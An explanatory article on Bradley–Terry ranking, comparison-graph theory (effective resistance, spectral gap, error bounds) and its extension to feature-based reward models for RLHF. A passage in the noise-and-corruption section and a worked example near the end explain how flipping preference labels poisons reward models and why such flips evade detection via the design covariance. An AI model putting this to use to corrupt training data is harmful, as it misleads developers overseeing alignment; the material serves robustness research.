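# Which results about vulnerable comparison graphs carry over to Bradley–Terry models with features

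## What is a Bradley–Terry model, and what changes when items become feature vectors?

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model that uses pairwise comparisons to give each item a score. The chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Statisticians have used it to rank sports teams, foods, journals and, lately, chatbots. Developers also use it to train reward models, which grade a language model's responses during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models.

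For a fixed list of items, such as teams, the estimated scores depend heavily on which items have been compared. If two groups of teams have met only once, that match alone determines the estimated gap between the groups, and a false result can reverse it. Statisticians represent the comparisons as a graph and have proved many theorems about such graphs. Those theorems do not apply as written to a reward model, because it has no fixed list of items and scores any prompt and response through their features.

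### Scores from comparisons

Suppose a tasting panel compares three soups, A, B and C.

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first soup | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 20 | 2/3 |
| B and C | 30 | 20 | 2/3 |
| A and C | 10 | 8 | 4/5 |

The Bradley–Terry model gives each soup i a score u_i and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(u_i − u_j), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ equals one half at t = 0 and approaches 1 as t grows. Scores of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C reproduce the panel's records exactly. A gap of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means odds of two to one. Adding gaps multiplies the odds, so A beats C at odds of four to one. Real records rarely fit this well. If A had won only five of its ten meetings with C, no three scores could have matched all the shares, and the fitted scores would only have approximated them.

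The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change any win probability. The software guide *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) shows this with citations among four statistics journals, where each citation counts as a win for the cited journal. When *Biometrika* is set to zero, the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B* scores 0.269. When the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* is set to zero, *Biometrika* scores 0.4796 and *Series B* scores 0.7485, so the difference between them is still 0.269.

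The usual way to find the scores is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the recorded outcomes most probable by maximising the sum of log σ(u_winner − u_loser) over all comparisons. Fang and colleagues note that this is a form of logistic regression. If e_i is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, a comparison of A with B has the difference vector z = e_A − e_B = (1, −1, 0), and the gap u_A − u_B is the dot product u·z. At the maximum, the sum of (y − p)z over all comparisons is zero, where y is 1 if the first option won and 0 if it lost, and p is the fitted chance that it wins. For listed items, each item's expected wins therefore equal its recorded wins. Soup A won 28 times, and its expected wins under the scores above are 30 × 2/3 + 10 × 4/5 = 28.

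Finite best-fitting scores do not always exist. If A had won all forty of its comparisons, raising A's score would always improve the fit, so no finite score would be best. Ford proved in 1957 that finite, unique best-fitting scores exist exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. A penalty on large scores, known as regularisation, keeps the estimates finite in every case.

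### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has one node per item and an edge between any two items that were compared. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) weights each edge by m_ij, the number of times its two items were compared, regardless of which one won. For the soups, the graph is a triangle with weights 30, 30 and 10.

The graph Laplacian L holds the same information as a matrix. To build it, form z zᵀ for each comparison (the square table of products of the entries of z) and add up all seventy tables:

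| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40 | −30 | −10 |
| **B** | −30 | 60 | −30 |
| **C** | −10 | −30 | 40 |

Each diagonal entry of the graph Laplacian L counts an item's comparisons, and each other entry is minus the number of times two items were compared. For any scores u, uᵀLu equals the sum of m_ij(u_i − u_j)² over all pairs. If this sum is zero, adding u to the items' scores doesn't change the probability of any observed outcome, so the change can't be detected from the data. Adding the same constant to every score always has this property. If the graph consists of two disconnected pieces, adding a constant to the scores in only one piece does too. The theory repeatedly uses two quantities computed from L. The effective resistance between two items measures how uncertain the gap between their scores is, and the spectral gap is near zero when the graph is almost disconnected.

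### From listed items to features

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how a reward model arrives at a score. A language model reads a prompt x and a response y and produces a list of numbers φ(x, y), often its internal state at the end of the text. A last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward is θ·φ(x, y). The list has 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The chance that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ is then

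σ(θ·z), with z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′).

This is the linear contextual Bradley–Terry model. The likelihood is the same as in the soup example, but z no longer holds a single 1 and a single −1, and the unknowns are now one weight per feature instead of one score per item. The exact statements apply only when φ stays fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network along with the last layer, which changes φ during training.

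The design covariance, Σ, is the average of z zᵀ over the N comparisons in the data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses a matrix of the same form and calls it the empirical feature covariance. Despite the name, the formula does not subtract the mean of z. Swapping the two responses in a comparison turns z into −z, so the mean depends on the arbitrary order in which responses are listed, while z zᵀ stays the same.

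Regression on features is much older than language models. Springall (1973), in *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model*, fitted response surfaces to paired comparisons and applied the method to food testing. In the soup example, we would replace the names A, B and C with measurements such as salt and fat, and estimate how much each measurement contributes to a soup's score. The fitted model can then score a soup that nobody has tasted, which a table of three scores cannot do.

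The features may miss important differences between items. An article on an earlier version of the R software, also titled *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, refits the model to the four journals with country of origin as the only feature. The residual deviance, a measure of misfit, is 1,139, compared with 4.3 for the model with a separate score for each journal. The two American journals share a score of −1.273 relative to the British ones, although their separate scores were −0.48 and −2.95. The two British journals have identical features, so z = 0 for any comparison between them, and the 505 citations they exchanged do not affect the estimate.

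Some statistical models add a term for each item to capture differences the features don't explain. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* predicts the outcomes of fights between flat lizards from body length plus a term for each lizard, and finds that these individual terms vary widely. The linear reward model has no such term, so anything φ does not record cannot affect the reward.

There are also more ways to shift the scores without changing the preference probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward model that only compares responses to the same prompt therefore has one free constant for each prompt, while a ranked list has just one. In the linear case, this is because a feature that depends only on the prompt has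 the same value for both responses and cancels out of z.

### One comparison per prompt

Typical preference datasets leave little alternative to features because they have too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each item. Fang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, has 136,000 comparisons among 53 models, while HH-RLHF, a widely used set of judgments about helpful and harmless responses, has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 prompt–response pairs. Each HH-RLHF comparison therefore involves about two new pairs, and the comparison graph is roughly 160,000 separate edges. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons, while typical preference data have N/2. For 320,000 pairs, N log N is about four million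 before constants.

A model with one score per prompt–response pair would fail here for two reasons. First, no chain of comparisons links one edge to another, so each edge has its own free constant. Second, within each edge, one response has won the only comparison, so Ford's condition fails and the fitted gap between their scores is infinite. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method for learning preference strength, makes the second point about any unregularised fit to single yes-or-no labels.

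Repeated judgments of the same pair can fix only the second failure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required three to five annotators for each of its 40,476 samples, each of which pairs responses from two different models. The extra judgments add data to an edge but don't connect it to any other. Collecting several responses per prompt helps a little more. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 5,386 pairs over 2,243 prompts, mostly one accepted response against two or three rejected ones, so its graph consists largely of small stars, with no connections between different prompts.

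Shared features can link comparisons that are disconnected in the graph. Suppose one prompt is about tides and another is about bread, and each response has two features, whether it cites a source and whether it includes a worked example. On the tides prompt, annotators compare two responses that differ only in the citation, so the feature difference is z = (1, 0). On the bread prompt, they compare a response that has both features with one that has neither, so z = (1, 1). The graph has two separate edges, but with enough judgments on each, we can estimate θ₁ from the first comparison and θ₁ + θ₂ from the second, then subtract to get θ₂. Both weights then apply to prompts that no annotator has seen. If both comparisons had z = (1, 0), the data would not constrain θ₂ at all, and (0, 1) would be a weak direction, meaning one along which the data constrain the reward little or not at all.

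Fang and colleagues conclude that disconnected graphs are not a problem when all prompts share one scoring function. The toy example suggests that this holds only if the difference vectors together cover the directions of interest. *ResponseRank* gives a case where they may not. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with a program. Comparing responses to different prompts would provide that basis, and Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason against it, but the common practice is to compare responses to the same prompt.

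### Noise and corruption

In a Bradley–Terry model, some labels favor the lower-valued item even when nobody has made a mistake, as when soup B beat soup A ten times in thirty. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by supposing that each response has a true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. They also calculate how often labels match the true order when the values of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s and annotators have sharpness β. Labels match about 67% of the time when β²s² = 1 and about 84% when β²s² = 10, so a third of the labels can be wrong without any cheating.

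More data reduce the effect of this kind of noise on a score. With thirty comparisons of A and B alone, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.39; with three thousand, it is about 0.04. The noise often has to be averaged out across different pairs. In one dataset used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), most comparisons have a single labeller, so only other comparisons with overlapping features can offset that annotator's quirks. Careless labelling also adds a distortion that more data do not remove. If annotators reverse one label in ten at random, A still ranks above B, but its expected share of wins falls from 66.7% to 63.3% and the gap shrinks from 0.69 to 0.55.

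Corruption differs in that someone chooses which records to falsify. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. A label flip reverses the recorded winner of an existing comparison without changing the size of the dataset. An added comparison is a new record whose responses and winner the attacker chooses. Their paper is about Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but both definitions also apply to reward models.

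Flipping a comparison and adding one also differ in a way that follows from the definitions. If each comparison is stored as a vector z, the winner minus the loser, a flip replaces z with −z. This leaves z zᵀ unchanged, so the design covariance and, for listed items, the comparison graph stay the same, and nobody can detect the flip by inspecting them. An added comparison contributes its own z and generally changes both.

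Flipping five of A's twenty wins over B makes the record 15–15, which reduces the gap between their scores from 0.69 to zero if we consider only that pair. With 3,000 comparisons split in the same ratio, 500 flips have the same effect, even though noise would blur the gap by only 0.04. More data reduces the noise but not the effect of deliberately flipping a fixed share of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues observe that research on robust preference training has mainly dealt with random noise and shifts in the data, so its guarantees may not cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

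With one score per item, flipping the comparison on an isolated edge can change only the scores of the two items it connects. In the contextual model, a flip shifts θ, which changes the reward gap between any two responses whose features differ along the direction of the shift, including responses to prompts whose comparisons the attacker left unchanged.

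## What does the comparison graph say about how precise a ranking is?

When every label is honest, the error in a fitted score gap comes from chance, and its size depends on which pairs the data compare and how often. The standard error of the gap between A and C would be 0.79 if it were estimated only from the soup panel's ten comparisons of A with C. In the full model it is 0.45, because the thirty comparisons of A with B and the thirty of B with C also give information about that gap. An analogy with electrical circuits gives the rule for combining direct and indirect evidence.

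### The electrical picture

Each item can be treated as a junction in a circuit, and each comparison as a one-ohm resistor between two junctions. Thirty comparisons of the same pair are thirty resistors in parallel, with a combined resistance of 1/30 ohm. Resistances along a chain add up, so the route from A through B to C has resistance 1/30 + 1/30 = 1/15 ohm, which is equivalent to fifteen direct comparisons of A and C. Adding the ten actual direct comparisons makes 25, so the effective resistance between A and C is 1/25 ohm.

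For a general graph, send one unit of current in at item i and out at item j. The voltages v solve Lv = e_i − e_j, where L is the graph Laplacian, and the effective resistance is the voltage difference between i and j:

R_ij = (e_i − e_j)ᵀ L⁺ (e_i − e_j).

L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, which inverts L after setting aside the undetectable constant shift of all scores.

A comparison between evenly matched items is more informative than one whose outcome is almost certain, so when computing standard errors, each comparison gets a conductance (the inverse of resistance) of p(1−p) instead of 1, where p is the chance that the first item wins. The Laplacian with these weights is the curvature matrix H, the second derivative of the training loss. The variance of a fitted gap is approximately the effective resistance computed from H. The square root of that resistance is the approximate standard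 error, which is 0.45 for the soup panel. If all the compared items are evenly matched, p(1−p) is 1/4 for every comparison, so the variance is about four times the unweighted resistance.

The spectral gap, λ₂, describes the whole graph with one number, the smallest value of uᵀLu among all score changes u whose entries average to zero and have squares that sum to one. A small λ₂ therefore means that some sizeable change in the scores barely alters the differences between compared items.

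### Two triangles and a bridge

Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, with one comparison for each pair, and items 4, 5 and 6 form another. A single comparison of 3 with 4 joins the two triangles.

| Pair | Effective resistance | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | One direct resistor beside a two-step path |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | The bridge is the only path |
| 1 and 6 | 7/3 | 2/3 + 1 + 2/3 along the chain |

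With 100 comparisons on every edge and evenly matched items, the standard errors of these gaps are 0.16, 0.20 and 0.31.

The leverage of an edge is its weight times the effective resistance between its ends. Here it is 1 for the bridge and 2/3 for each of the six triangle edges. The total is 5, which matches the general rule that leverages in a connected graph with n items add up to n − 1. A leverage of 1 means that the fitted gap on that edge reproduces the edge's own record exactly, since no other comparison affects it. On a triangle edge, about a third of the information about the gap comes from the route through the third item.

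The spectral gap of this graph is (5 − √17)/2, about 0.44. A triangle on its own has a gap of 3, and six items with all fifteen pairs compared have a gap of 6. The change in scores that produces the low value raises every score in one triangle and lowers every score in the other, so the bridge is the only comparison that strongly constrains it.

Adding a second bridge, between items 2 and 5, raises the spectral gap to 1 and reduces the leverage of each bridge to 0.7. This illustrates Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, which states that adding a comparison to any graph never increases any effective resistance or reduces the spectral gap of L.

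### From the spectral gap to effective resistance

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, measured the error of a ranking in two ways, for a class of models that includes Bradley–Terry. One measure is the squared error of the fitted gaps, averaged over the N comparisons in the data. For maximum likelihood this is of order n/N on every connected graph, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The leverages explain this rate, because the variance of each compared gap is proportional to its resistance, and the resistances sum to n − 1 over all comparisons, so they average (n − 1)/N. The error measure covers only compared pairs, so it can miss large uncertainties. In the two-triangle graph, it leaves out the gap between items 1 and 6, which is the most uncertain.

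Their other measure, the squared error of the scores themselves, does depend on the graph. Averaged over items, the error is at most a constant divided by λ₂. The constant depends on how far apart the true scores can be. Some limit on the scores is necessary, because Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows without bound if the scores can be arbitrarily large.

The average error over items may still be small when one item is badly placed. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, bounded the largest error for any single item on any connected graph, given enough comparisons per pair. Their bound also contains 1/λ₂, and it multiplies part of the error by the ratio between the largest and smallest numbers of opponents an item has. That ratio is n − 1 when one item is compared with all the others and they are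 never compared with each other.

Relying on the spectral gap, λ₂, can make ranking look much harder than it is. The largest resistance in a graph lies between 1/(nλ₂) and 2/λ₂, which is a wide range. In a chain of 100 items, where each item is compared only with its neighbours, the largest resistance is 99, while 2/λ₂ is about 2,000.

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that resistance is a better measure than the spectral gap. They assumed k comparisons on every edge and fitted scores by least squares to the logarithm of each edge's win ratio. They measured error by the angle between the estimated and true vectors of strengths, where an item's strength is e raised to its score. For large k, the error is at most of order √(R_max/k), where R_max is the largest resistance. They proved that no method can guarantee an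 error below the order of √(R_avg/k), where R_avg is the average resistance over all pairs. The table compares the growth of their bound with that of an earlier spectral-gap bound by Negahban and coauthors, leaving out logarithms, k and the spread of the strengths.

| Graph with n items | Spectral-gap bound | Resistance bound |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | n² | √n |
| Star | √n | constant |
| Two stars joined at their centres | n^1.5 | constant |
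| Two dense clusters joined by a long chain | n^3.5 | √n |
| Sparse uniformly random graph | constant | constant |

The two bounds agree on the uniformly random graph, so the choice between them matters most for graphs that have bottlenecks or whose items have very uneven numbers of opponents. However, the method of Hendrickx and colleagues is seriously limited in practice, because the logarithm of the win ratio is infinite when one item wins every comparison on an edge, which always happens with one comparison per edge.

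Maximum likelihood avoids that problem. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, bounded its error separately for each pair. With enough data, the error in the estimated gap between i and j is of order √R_ij, up to a logarithm and a factor that depends on how lopsided the compared pairs are. This nearly matches the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates.

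Chen also studied n items arranged in a line, with each item compared only to those within r places of it. Given enough comparisons per pair, the gap between the two ends is nearly as easy to estimate as the gap between neighbours once r is around √n. With 10,000 items, that means an r of about 100. A path between the ends then takes about 100 steps, but there are so many parallel paths that the resistance stays low. The weakness of Chen's theorem is its compatibility condition, which compares two quantities on every edge and is hard to check for an arbitrary graph.

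### A bound for each pair without the extra condition

Han and colleagues removed that condition in October 2026. Their theorem concerns a sequence of growing graphs and makes these assumptions:

- The choice of comparisons is fixed in advance, and the outcomes are independent draws from a true Bradley–Terry model.
- The range of true scores, κ, stays bounded as n grows.
- The spectral gap λ₂ of the curvature matrix H at the true scores grows faster than (log n)².

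For large n, with probability at least 1 − 1/n², finite and unique best-fitting scores then exist, and for every pair at once

error in the gap between i and j ≤ C [ √(e^κ R_ij log n) + e^κ (log n)²/λ₂ ],

where C is a universal constant and R_ij is the effective resistance computed from H. The bound has a resistance term for the particular pair and a remainder that is the same for all pairs. It contains no ratio between the largest and smallest numbers of opponents.

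The proof takes one Newton step from the true scores towards the maximum of the log-likelihood. At the true scores, the gradient is the sum of (y − p)z over all comparisons, which is noise with mean zero and covariance H. The step multiplies this noise by H⁺, so the gap between the scores of items i and j then has variance aᵀH⁺HH⁺a = aᵀH⁺a, where a = e_i − e_j. This variance is the effective resistance between i and j.

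The step does not quite reach the maximum, because the curvature changes as the scores move. To bound the remaining gap, Han and colleagues send a unit of current from i to j, multiply the voltage drop across each edge by the edge's leverage, and add up the results. They prove that this sum is at most of order (log n)/λ₂. Chen had instead followed a sequence of steps and needed the compatibility condition to control the accumulated error.

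The assumption about λ₂ excludes graphs with a severe bottleneck. If c comparisons cross between two equal halves of the items, setting u to +1 on one half and −1 on the other shows that λ₂, the spectral gap of L, is at most 4c/n. The assumption therefore requires c to grow faster than n(log n)², although this calculation is not a theorem in the paper. The theorem does not cover two large clusters joined by a handful of comparisons.

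Can a better proof remove the remainder? Han and colleagues show that it cannot in general, using an example that they found with the language model GPT-6. Two hub items each face all n − 2 other items L times, but never face each other. One hub has a true score of log 2, the other has −log 2, and everyone else has 0. Thousands of two-step paths can connect the hubs, so the resistance between them is tiny. For large n, the error in their estimated gap is approximately

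3Z/√((n−2)L) + 3/(4L),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Adding more items shrinks the random part but leaves the bias of 3/(4L) unchanged. Each ordinary item takes part in only 2L comparisons, so its own score stays noisy, and because the logistic function is curved, this noise does not average out of the gap between the hubs. With 2,048 items, the bias exceeds the typical random error until L reaches about 201.

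The same bias limits the use of confidence intervals. For a pair chosen in advance, Han and colleagues prove that the error divided by √R_ij approaches a standard normal distribution if λ₂²R_ij grows faster than (log n)⁴. An interval of ±1.96√R_ij around the gap between the fitted scores then contains the true gap about 95% of the time. The condition is most likely to fail for the pairs with the lowest resistance, because their random error can become so small that the bias is no longer negligible in comparison.

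### What the simulations add

Han and colleagues simulated uniformly random graphs of 2,048 to 16,384 items in which each pair had at most one comparison. The intervals covered the true gap close to 95% of the time. The largest error for any pair, averaged over 1,000 trials, fell from 4.08 to 2.31 as the graphs grew. This decrease agrees with the theorem, but the true scores spanned only about 3, so estimates for all pairs at once become precise very slowly when comparisons are this sparse.

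They then took 8,192 items and increased the number of comparisons involving a group of twenty. The average error for pairs within the group fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but the coverage of the intervals for those pairs dropped substantially, as expected given the bias. Coverage for the other pairs stayed near 95%.

A third test used the real schedule of men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches. Each player had between 21 and 1,503 matches. The researchers fitted scores to the actual results, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated new results on the same schedule. This tests the theory on an uneven graph but doesn't test whether tennis follows the Bradley–Terry model. For nine selected pairs of players, including four pairs who had never met, the intervals contained the true score gap in 93.6% to 96.4% of the simulations.

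In the tennis network, the remainder in the bound is also much larger than the error it is meant to cover. The network's spectral gap is about 2, far below (log n)², which is about 49. Even without the constants, the remainder comes to about 24, nearly five times the full range of the players' scores. The error it is meant to cover was only 1.6% to 10.3% of √R_ij for the nine pairs. On a graph like this one, the resistance predicts the error of a particular pair well, while the spectral-gap term allows for worst cases that may not occur.

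### Extra honest comparisons in uneven places

Extra honest comparisons can harm some estimators, even though Rayleigh's principle suggests they can only help. Researchers study this with a semi-random model, in which each pair of items is first compared with the same probability p, and an adversary then adds comparisons with honest outcomes between any pairs it chooses. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, point out that the adversary need not be an attacker. For example, if a research team adds new items halfway through a study, the original items end up with more comparisons among themselves.

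The trouble is clearest for the spectral method, which estimates scores from a random walk. At each step, the walk chooses each opponent of the current item with probability 1/d, where d is the largest number of opponents of any item. It moves to the chosen opponent with probability equal to that opponent's share of wins against the current item, and otherwise stays at the current item. The long-run share of time at each item estimates its strength. If the adversary gives a few items many new opponents, d rises, and the walk stays for long periods at items with few opponents.

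The spectral gap that governs such walks is normalised for the number of comparisons each item has, and it can fall when comparisons are added. Suppose the two-triangle graph has ten comparisons instead of one for each pair within a triangle, while the bridge still has one. The ordinary spectral gap rises from 0.44 to 0.64, but the normalised one falls from 0.20 to 0.03, because the bridge now accounts for a much smaller share of each triangle's comparisons.

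Lee and colleagues prove that the plain spectral method is as accurate as it would be under uniform sampling, up to constants, if the walk's spectral gap stays above a positive constant and the sampling is not too uneven. When the gap shrinks, they restore it by giving less weight to comparisons in crowded parts of the graph. In simulations with three blocks of items and very uneven sampling, this reweighting kept the gap roughly steady and reduced the error, especially as the number of items, n, grew. It made little difference on uniformly random graphs. Their proof that the reweighted method matches the accuracy achieved under uniform sampling applies only to fairly dense graphs, where the base rate gives each item at least on the order of √n opponents.

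Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced this repair in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, where they used it with maximum likelihood to find the K best items. Their algorithm gives the comparisons weights between 0 and 1, chosen to make the spectral gap as large as possible while limiting each item's total weight. It uses only the graph, not the outcomes of the comparisons. The number of comparisons they need is within a factor of (log n)² of the minimum for any method.

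Much of the difficulty with maximum likelihood lay in the proofs. Earlier proofs assumed independent edges and similar numbers of opponents, and an adversary can violate both assumptions. Han and colleagues show that maximum likelihood without reweighting estimates all gaps consistently when each pair's chance of a comparison is at least p_min and n·p_min grows faster than (log n)². Above that minimum, the chances can vary arbitrarily between pairs, provided that the choices are independent. In the two-hub example, the general bound of Yang and colleagues with equal weights would require L to be of order n⁴(log n)², whereas the result of Han and colleagues requires L only to grow faster than (log n)².

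### False labels

All these theorems assume that i beats j with probability σ(u_i − u_j) in every comparison. The semi-random adversary chooses which pairs to compare, but not who wins. If someone falsifies labels, the sum of (y − p)z at the true scores no longer has mean zero, so the first step of the argument linking the error to resistance fails.

Suppose the two-triangle graph has 100 comparisons on each edge, all six items are equally good, and every record is 50–50. An attacker then reverses ten results on the bridge, changing its record to 60–40. Because the bridge has leverage 1, the fitted gap between the triangles moves from 0 to 0.41. The estimated standard error on the bridge remains about 0.20, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.81 and excludes the true gap of 0.

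## How does the design covariance take the place of the graph?

The precision results for ranked items all use the graph Laplacian L. For a reward model, NΣ takes its place because both are sums of z zᵀ, where z is e_i − e_j in L and a difference of feature vectors in NΣ. Some theorems about L hold for every matrix of this form, while others require z to be e_i − e_j.

### The graph as a special case

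*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an exact link between the design covariance and the graph. With a single prompt and a one-hot feature for each response (1 for that response and 0 for all others), every difference vector is e_i − e_j, and Σ = L/N. For the soup panel, Σ is the Laplacian with each entry divided by 70.

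Most features are shared between items. Suppose soup A has 2 grams of salt per litre, B has 1 and C has none, and the score is θ times the salt content. With θ = 0.69, this model reproduces the panel's records exactly, as the three separate scores did. NΣ is now the single number 30 × 1² + 30 × 1² + 10 × 2² = 100.

### An error bound for any fixed features

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in d fixed features, that no feature vector is longer than M, and that the true weights θ* sum to zero and have length at most B. They fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood among weights that meet the same limits. Their Lemma 3.1 states that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

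(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C² [ (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N) + λB² ],

where C is a universal constant and γ is a lower limit on p(1−p). Two rewards can differ by at most 2MB, so the proof uses γ = 1/(2 + e^(2MB) + e^(−2MB)). (The lemma as printed has MB in the exponents, but the proof needs 2MB.)

The proof has three steps. First, the second derivative of the average loss is at least γΣ, because each comparison contributes p(1−p) z zᵀ to it. Second, θ̂ fits the data at least as well as θ*, so the increase in loss due to curvature can't exceed the decrease due to the slope at θ*. Third, that slope is an average of mean-zero noise terms (y − p)z, and its squared norm, weighted by (Σ + λI)⁻¹, is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/N.

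Without the λ term, the left side is the mean squared error of the fitted gaps over the N comparisons. Shah and colleagues bounded this error for listed items, and Zhu and colleagues generalise that result, replacing the number of items n with the number of features d.

The bound therefore limits the error only in directions that the comparisons cover. Suppose v is a direction with v·z = 0 for every comparison, so that Σv = 0. With λ = 0, adding any multiple of v to θ̂ leaves the left side unchanged. A positive λ doesn't help, because the lemma's limit on the error along v is then at least CB, while the assumption about the length of the weights already limits that error to 2B without any data.

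For a single contrast a that the data do cover, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the lemma with λ = 0 into

error in a·θ̂ ≤ (C/γ) √( (d + log(1/δ)) · aᵀ(NΣ)⁺a ).

The last factor is the formula for effective resistance, with NΣ in place of L. The factor d appears because the bound covers every contrast at once. With one-hot features d equals n, so the bound is of order √(nR), whereas the main term in Han and colleagues' bound for listed items is √(R log n). The constant 1/γ can also be very large. It is about 9.5 if rewards can differ by at most 2, but about 22,000 if they can differ by 10.

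So the lemma is a good guide to which directions the data constrain, but it gives poor error bars, and large-sample theory gives better ones. Zhu and colleagues also show that, for a fixed number of features, the estimate becomes approximately normal as N grows. The variance of a fitted gap is then about aᵀH⁻¹a, where H is the curvature matrix, as in the graph case.

### Which gaps the data determine

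*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that no amount of data can rank two items i and j in a graph unless a chain of comparisons links them. The difference vectors along such a chain sum to e_i − e_j.

The same test works for features in a more general form. The data determine a contrast a exactly when a is a weighted sum of the difference vectors, that is, when it lies in their span. The weights can be any numbers, and the comparisons can come from unrelated prompts. In the example of tides and bread, (0, 1) is the bread comparison (1, 1) minus the tides comparison (1, 0). If a lies outside the span, some direction v is perpendicular to every difference vector z but not to a. Adding a multiple of v to θ can then give the gap any value without changing the probability of any recorded label. Statisticians call a contrast that passes the test estimable.

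Comparisons can determine only differences between rewards, even though a reward model gives a score for a single response. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference vector is (0, 1), so the data determine θ₂. They don't determine the first response's reward, θ₁ + θ₂, because θ₁ cancels out of every comparison. As λ shrinks, the uncertainty of the first response's feature vector grows without limit, while the uncertainty of the difference vector stays below 1.

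Parallel, non-overlapping slices of feature space take the place of a graph's connected pieces. Two prompt–response pairs are in the same slice if the difference between their features lies in the span. It follows directly from the definitions that the data determine every gap within a slice, including gaps between responses that no annotator has seen, but no gap between slices.

With real-valued features, exact failures may be uncommon. The 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF can easily span the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA 7B's features, apart from any features that depend only on the prompt. Near-failures are more likely, and resistance measures them.

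### When finite weights exist

Ford's condition for finite scores also has an exact counterpart. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) derives it from a result of Albert and Anderson on logistic regression. Each z is the winner's features minus the loser's. The data are separable if some direction v has v·z ≥ 0 for every comparison and v·z > 0 for at least one. Moving the weights along v then always improves the fit, so no finite weights are best. If the difference vectors span the feature space, finite and unique best-fitting weights exist exactly when the data are not separable.

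For listed items, the items with the highest value of a separating direction v always form a group that won every comparison they had with the rest. Ford's condition forbids this split, so Butler and Whelan can check the condition by tracing chains of wins through the graph. If chains run both ways between two items, the fitted probability that one beats the other is strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only one way, the item at the head of the chain has a fitted probability of 1 of beating the other. If there are no chains, the data don't determine the probability.

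When Butler and Whelan add a single feature, a home advantage that is the same for every team, they have to repeat the search because each conclusion about the home advantage can lead to new ones about the teams. With general features, the test is a linear program.

Shared features can make the best-fitting weights finite where separate scores would be infinite. Take three comparisons on three prompts, each judged once, with winner-minus-loser vectors (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). A separating direction v would need v₁ ≥ 0, v₂ ≥ v₁ and v₂ ≤ 0, which forces v to be zero, so no such direction exists and the best-fitting weights are finite (both are 0). With a separate score for each response, the graph would consist of three isolated edges, and the fitted score gap across each edge would be infinite.

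Too many features have the opposite effect. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, as they typically are when there are fewer comparisons than features, some v satisfies v·z = 1 for every difference vector z. The data are then separable whatever the annotators chose, and only a penalty or a limit such as B keeps the weights finite.

### Resistance and leverage

Replacing L with NΣ gives every estimable contrast a resistance,

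R_a = aᵀ(NΣ)⁺a.

The soups show how a shared feature changes the values. Soup D has 3 grams of salt per litre, and nobody has tasted it.

| Pair | Resistance with separate scores | Resistance with salt as the only feature |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| A and C | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| D and C | infinite | 0.09 |

Including the weights p(1−p) lowers the standard error of the gap between A and B from 0.35 to 0.23, but the standard error of the gap between A and C stays at 0.45.

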